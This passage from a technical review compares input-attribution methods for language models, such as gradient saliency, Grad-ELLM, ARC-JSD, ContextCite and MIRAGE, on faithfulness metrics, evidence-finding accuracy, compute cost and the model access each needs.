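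The table shows four of the combinations, including the narrowest significant win for a Scope (LLaMA-3.2 3B), the widest (Qwen2.5 3B) and the loss (Gemma-3 4B). The test replaced the top-ranked tokens with zero vectors, and a more negative number means a larger drop in log-probability.

| Method | LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | LLaMA-3.2 3B, translation | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
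| Random | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.19 | −1.39 | −0.61 | −1.34 |
| Input times gradient | −1.28 | −1.39 | −0.77 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.34 | −0.78 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.55 | −0.76 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.41 | −0.80 | −1.20 |

The ten significant leads ranged from 0.03 to 0.16. With 1,000 passages, even a lead of 0.03 is statistically significant, but it makes little practical difference. On LLaMA-3.2 1B with LAMBADA, input times gradient achieved 96% of Fisher Scope's improvement over a random ranking. The comparison also slightly favored the Scopes, because Liu and colleagues picked the best of three Scopes but the best of only two older methods, and they made these picks on the same passages they used to test the difference.

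Semantic Scope, which is plain gradient saliency with a logit as the target, beat both older methods in only six of the 12 combinations. All ten significant wins came from Fisher Scope or Temperature Scope. This is surprising because AOPC measures the log-probability of the correct token, and neither of these Scopes uses the identity of that token. Liu and colleagues suggest that the context tokens that change the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on most.

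A simpler reason may be that AOPC measures log-probability, whereas Semantic Scope and input times gradient use a logit, which does not account for the scores of competing tokens. Adding a gradient of the log-probability to the comparison would show whether attributing the whole distribution has any further advantage.

A similar test ranked the older methods very differently. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) also overwrote tokens with zero vectors. They measured how much probability the correct token kept when they overwrote the top-ranked tokens, and how much it kept when they overwrote all the others. They then subtracted the first number from the second, so a higher score is better. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on factual sentences to complete (Known 1000), questions about a passage (SQuAD) and film reviews (IMDb).

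| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Input times gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Their own method is a modified backward pass that uses linear approximations of the attention and MLP steps. It gives equal weight to the content each step passes on and the mechanism that controls how much of it gets through.

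On SQuAD, the plain gradient did worse than random, and integrated gradients did far better than input times gradient. In the zero-vector tests by Liu and colleagues, plain saliency was always far better than random. On the LLaMA models, integrated gradients did worse than input times gradient in three of the four combinations and about equally well in the fourth. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues used norms for every method, which removes the sign from integrated gradients and input times gradient. Signs probably matter more in a test that keeps only the top-ranked tokens, since an unsigned score can keep a token that counts against the answer. This is only a guess, because the models, datasets and prompts differ too. Neither study supports a general ranking of gradient methods, and changing the filler from zero vectors to padding might also affect the order.

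### Soft-NC and Soft-NS

AOPC uses only the ranking of the tokens, while Zhao and Shan's Soft-NS and Soft-NC use the tokens' scores as probabilities. Soft-NS, which measures sufficiency, keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. Soft-NC, which measures comprehensiveness, does the reverse, so the embedding of a token with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being set to zero.

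The test then measures how far the output distribution has moved, using the Hellinger distance, which is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1:

$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_v \big(\sqrt{P(v)} - \sqrt{P'(v)}\big)^2}.$$

If $P_0$ is the output for a prompt made entirely of zero vectors, the two measures are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \max\!\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{H(P, P_{\text{keep}})}{H(P, P_0)}\Big), \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H(P, P_{\text{remove}})}{H(P, P_0)}.$$

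Higher is better for both Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Huang and Chan point out that a method can raise both numbers by giving every token a higher score, because higher scores keep more of the text in the Soft-NS test and blank more of it in the Soft-NC test. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores also did better on Soft-NS, with 0.132 against 0.089 for integrated gradients. Of the seven real methods tested, only Huang and Chan's own beat random scores on Soft-NS. The same flaw may explain part of HETA's large lead on Soft-NC.

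Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the tokens, $\pi$. It raises each score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average of $s_i^\alpha$ is $\pi$. Suppose one method scores four tokens 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The first keeps 1.2 tokens on average and the second 2.7. With $\alpha \approx 3.48$, the second method's scores become about 0.69, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.17, so it also keeps 1.2 tokens on average, and the ranking stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

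They tested the corrected measures on five datasets, two of film reviews and one each of yes-or-no questions, questions about stories, and biographies. The table gives averages over all five for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model they used.

| Method | Corrected Soft-NS | Corrected Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Input times gradient | 0.59 | 0.37 |
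| Integrated gradients | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.59 | 0.42 |

All the methods beat random on sufficiency, but none came first on all three models. On comprehensiveness, input times gradient and integrated gradients did slightly worse than random on the 70B model. In Huang and Chan's curves for short film reviews, most methods had a clear advantage on sufficiency only when the test kept between 50% and 65% of the words. Below that, they did no better than random. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the methods rank the top words badly or because a model needs more than half of a sentence to make sense of it.

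### Grad-ELLM

Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method. It takes the gradient $w$ of the target token's logit with respect to the output of an attention step and scores each token, using its value vector $v_i$, by

$$H_i = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i\, w \cdot v_i\big),$$

then combines the scores from several layers. The factor $\lambda_i$ measures how well the token matches what the current position is looking for. The model's real attention weights would put almost everything on a few tokens, so Grad-ELLM rescales the raw matches to run from 0 to 1 instead. If three tokens have raw matches of 5, 2 and 1, their softmax weights are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, but their rescaled values are 1, 0.25 and 0.

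Grad-ELLM had the best average on corrected Soft-NC for all three models, but there are reasons to doubt that lead. On one of the two smaller models, the lead depended on the yes-or-no question dataset, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.40. A score above 1 means that blanking some of the prompt changed the output more than blanking all of it, so such scores may reflect the all-zero prompt more than the method. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM's average falls from 0.92 to 0.55, slightly below attention and two other methods. On the other small model, Grad-ELLM scored 0.520, compared with 0.499 for random scores. Huang and Chan also tuned the number of layers to combine for each dataset and model, using these same measures, while the other methods ran with fixed settings.

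Deletion tests based on rankings compared the same methods but had other winners: last-layer attention on Mistral-7B, and zeroing one token at a time on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Finding the marked sentence

Li and colleagues tested ARC-JSD on questions with labeled evidence sentences, using 440 from TyDi QA and 1,000 each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They measured top-1 accuracy, the share of questions for which the highest-scoring sentence is one the dataset marks as evidence. Difficulty varies widely because contexts average 4.8 sentences in TyDi QA, 51.1 in HotpotQA and 93.6 in MuSiQue. Guessing would find a single marked sentence about 21% of the time on TyDi QA and 1% of the time on MuSiQue.

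The ARC-JSD paper compares its method with ContextCite, MIRAGE and ALTI-Logit, which traces a token's logit back through the layers. On MuSiQue, ARC-JSD was the most accurate method with all four main models, which had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The average gain was about 10.7%, presumably in percentage points. The paper shows the accuracies themselves only in graphs. ARC-JSD also gave the best trade-off between accuracy and computation on two further models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

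The comparison with MIRAGE, the only gradient-based method in the test, is less informative than it looks. MIRAGE scores tokens, so Li and colleagues had to convert its output into sentence scores. They say they accumulated the token scores, but don't explain how. The choice matters because gradient norms are never negative, so a plain sum favours long sentences. Suppose a 40-token sentence has a score of 0.1 at every token, and a 10-token sentence has 2.0 at one token and 0.1 at the other nine. The sum ranks the long sentence first, by 4.0 to 2.9, while the average and the maximum both rank the short one first. MIRAGE was also designed to cite whole documents, and it agreed well with human labels when Qi and colleagues used it that way. A fairer test would try several conversions and include gradient saliency on the whole response.

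ARC-JSD's win over ContextCite also seems to conflict with the tests by Nematov and colleagues, in which leave-one-out did worse than random combinations of documents. The results probably differ because of repetition in the context. Each of their queries had several relevant documents that could overlap, whereas MuSiQue's questions are built to need particular facts, which the context may state only once. Deleting one sentence at a time works well when a fact appears only once, and scores for 94 sentences are very noisy when estimated from 32 random combinations.

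Top-1 accuracy is a lenient measure for questions that need several facts. In the Ratata example, a method that ranked the birth-date sentence first would count as a complete success, no matter how low it scored the linking sentence.

The measure can also be too strict. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check the models' answers when ARC-JSD had found the marked sentence. About 99% of those answers were correct, even for the 1.5B model on MuSiQue. A model that small surely gets many MuSiQue questions wrong, so most of its wrong answers must be among the cases counted as attribution failures. In some of these, ARC-JSD may have correctly identified the sentence that misled the model. Reporting attribution accuracy separately for right and wrong answers would make the results easier to interpret.

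### Counting passes

Counting how often each method runs the model is the simplest way to compare their compute. For an average MuSiQue context of 93.6 sentences, ARC-JSD needs about 95 forward passes, one with the full context and one with each sentence deleted. ContextCite needs 32 or 256, depending on the setting. MIRAGE needs two forward passes plus one backward pass for each response token traced, according to Qi and colleagues' own formula.

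Li and colleagues' table of compute estimates gives a different result. It uses the usual assumption that a forward pass takes $2P$ operations per token, where $P$ is the number of parameters. With $|C|$ sentences of $T$ tokens each, ARC-JSD runs the model about $|C|$ times on about $|C|$ sentences, so the table's total of $2PT|C|^2$ is right. But for ContextCite with 32 runs, the table gives $2PT \times 32^2$, which would be correct only if each run processed 32 sentences. ContextCite keeps each sentence with probability one half, so a run processes about $|C|/2$ sentences, or about 47 on MuSiQue, and the total is $2PT \times 32 \times |C|/2$ operations.

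The error for 256 runs is larger and in the opposite direction, because the table in effect counts 256 sentences per run for ContextCite when the context has only 94. For MIRAGE, the table gives $4PT|C|(2|C|+1)$, which also grows with the square of the number of sentences, although no term in MIRAGE's own formula does.

The table below compares the two ways of estimating compute, with ARC-JSD set to 1. The figures are calculated assuming that MIRAGE traces five tokens and that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass.

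| Method | Runs on MuSiQue | Cost from the runs | Cost in Li and colleagues' table |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-JSD | 95 forward | 1 | 1 |
| ContextCite, 32 runs | 32 forward | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| ContextCite, 256 runs | 256 forward | 1.4 | 7.5 |
| MIRAGE, five tokens | 2 forward, 5 backward | 0.12 | 4.0 |

On these assumptions, MIRAGE needs about an eighth as much compute as ARC-JSD, not four times as much, and would have to trace about 46 tokens to need the same amount. Li and colleagues' claimed speedup of up to three times therefore doesn't hold for gradient methods on long contexts with short responses. It is more plausible for short contexts, since ARC-JSD needs only six forward passes for a TyDi QA context of five sentences. ContextCite's 32 runs could cover every subset of five sentences, and with 256 runs most would be repeats.

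All these formulas leave out the query and the response, which the model also has to process on every pass. That is reasonable for a short answer. But when the response contains thousands of tokens of reasoning, processing it can take more computation than processing the context, and the number of passes then matters more than the length of the context.

Backward passes also take a lot of memory, because the software has to store every layer's intermediate results. Jantsch and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method for very large models and long contexts, although the method runs about 40 times faster on SQuAD than testing each model component with a separate forward pass.

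Measured times show large differences between gradient methods too. Huang and Chan timed several methods on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Seconds per review |
|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.63 |
| Input times gradient | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 |
| ReAGent | 17.5 |
| Zeroing one token at a time | 45.2 |

Gradient saliency is about 70 times faster than zeroing each token separately. The difference would be much smaller if whole sentences were removed instead, because a context has far fewer sentences than tokens.

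### Making leave-one-out cheaper

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts for leave-one-out, most of which should also work for ARC-JSD. The first saves computation without changing the scores. In each attention layer, a token's stored values depend only on earlier tokens, so deleting sentence 50 doesn't affect anything computed for sentences 1 to 49. Reusing those results roughly halves the computation for leave-one-out. ContextCite gains almost nothing from this, because a random combination usually leaves out one of the first few sentences, and on average only one sentence comes before the first gap. With reuse, ARC-JSD on MuSiQue needs about three times as much computation as ContextCite with 32 runs, instead of about six times.

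The second shortcut scores paragraphs first, as MExGen does, but discards the low-scoring ones before deleting sentences one at a time from the rest. If 90 sentences form 18 paragraphs of five and the method keeps three paragraphs, the model processes about 1,850 sentences in total instead of 8,100. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found a correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores on HotpotQA. The correlation would probably be lower for paragraphs whose sentences repeat the same information.

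The third shortcut, which has the largest effect, is to score the large model's response with a smaller model from the same family. An 8B model can do this for a 70B model with about a ninth of the computation. The small model can also filter the sources. When it discarded half of them, the remaining half still contained 90% of those that mattered to the large model. Combining the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, and attributing a response then took a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it.

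These results measure agreement with the large model's leave-one-out scores, so they have all the weaknesses of leave-one-out. Using a small model as a stand-in adds another, because a small model has usually learned fewer facts and may depend on a sentence that the large model could do without. If the 70B model learned in training who founded the shipyard and the 8B model didn't, the sentence about the Ayre brothers will get a high score from the 8B model even though the 70B model could answer without it.

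*Learning to Attribute with Attention* also reduces computation by training one surrogate on many examples, whereas ContextCite fits a new one for every response. The surrogate uses the model's attention to predict the effects of ablations. Training it still requires ablations, but attributing a new response afterwards does not. The method suits a service that attributes many responses from the same model.

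### What access each method needs

Gradient methods need the model's weights because backpropagation has to run through every layer. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that MIRAGE strictly requires them. They therefore couldn't use another labelled dataset, because PaLM, a closed Google model, had written its answers. Grad-ELLM also needs the model's weights.

Ablation methods need only the model's outputs. Leave-one-out and ContextCite use the log-probabilities of the response's own tokens, while ARC-JSD uses the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position. This difference doesn't matter with an open model, because every forward pass computes the whole distribution.

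Commercial interfaces have given users much less. In 2025, OpenAI's chat interface could return log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, but only with some models, and Anthropic's returned none.

Twenty candidates are often enough to put limits on a JSD score. Treating all the unlisted tokens as a single token gives a minimum, because merging tokens can only lower the JSD. Assuming that the two runs share no unlisted tokens gives the maximum, since those tokens then contribute half of their combined probability, in bits. In the earlier three-token example, suppose the interface lists only "two" and "four", and the remaining probability is 0.05 before the deletion and 0.10 after it. The JSD then lies between 0.317 and 0.386 bits. That is precise enough to rank a sentence with a strong effect, but not to apply the proposed cut-off of 0.02 bits to a long response. If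 1% of the probability is unlisted in both runs, the uncertainty is up to 0.01 bits per token, or 2 bits over 200 tokens.

Teacher forcing is the bigger obstacle for all three methods, because a chat interface typically returns probabilities only for the text it is generating. If the interface lets the user supply the beginning of a reply, the user can work around this by requesting one token at a time. For a 50-token response and a MuSiQue context, ARC-JSD would then take about 4,700 requests.

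A user can also have an open model score the closed model's response. Qi and colleagues suggest testing this with a smaller model to save computation, but they avoided it in their evaluation because the second model might never have generated that response. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel's shortcut uses a substitute model from the same family, but closed models often belong to families with no open models. A model from another family may have learned different facts and may process the same passage differently. Its scores could help find a supporting sentence, but they would be weak evidence of which sentence the closed model used.
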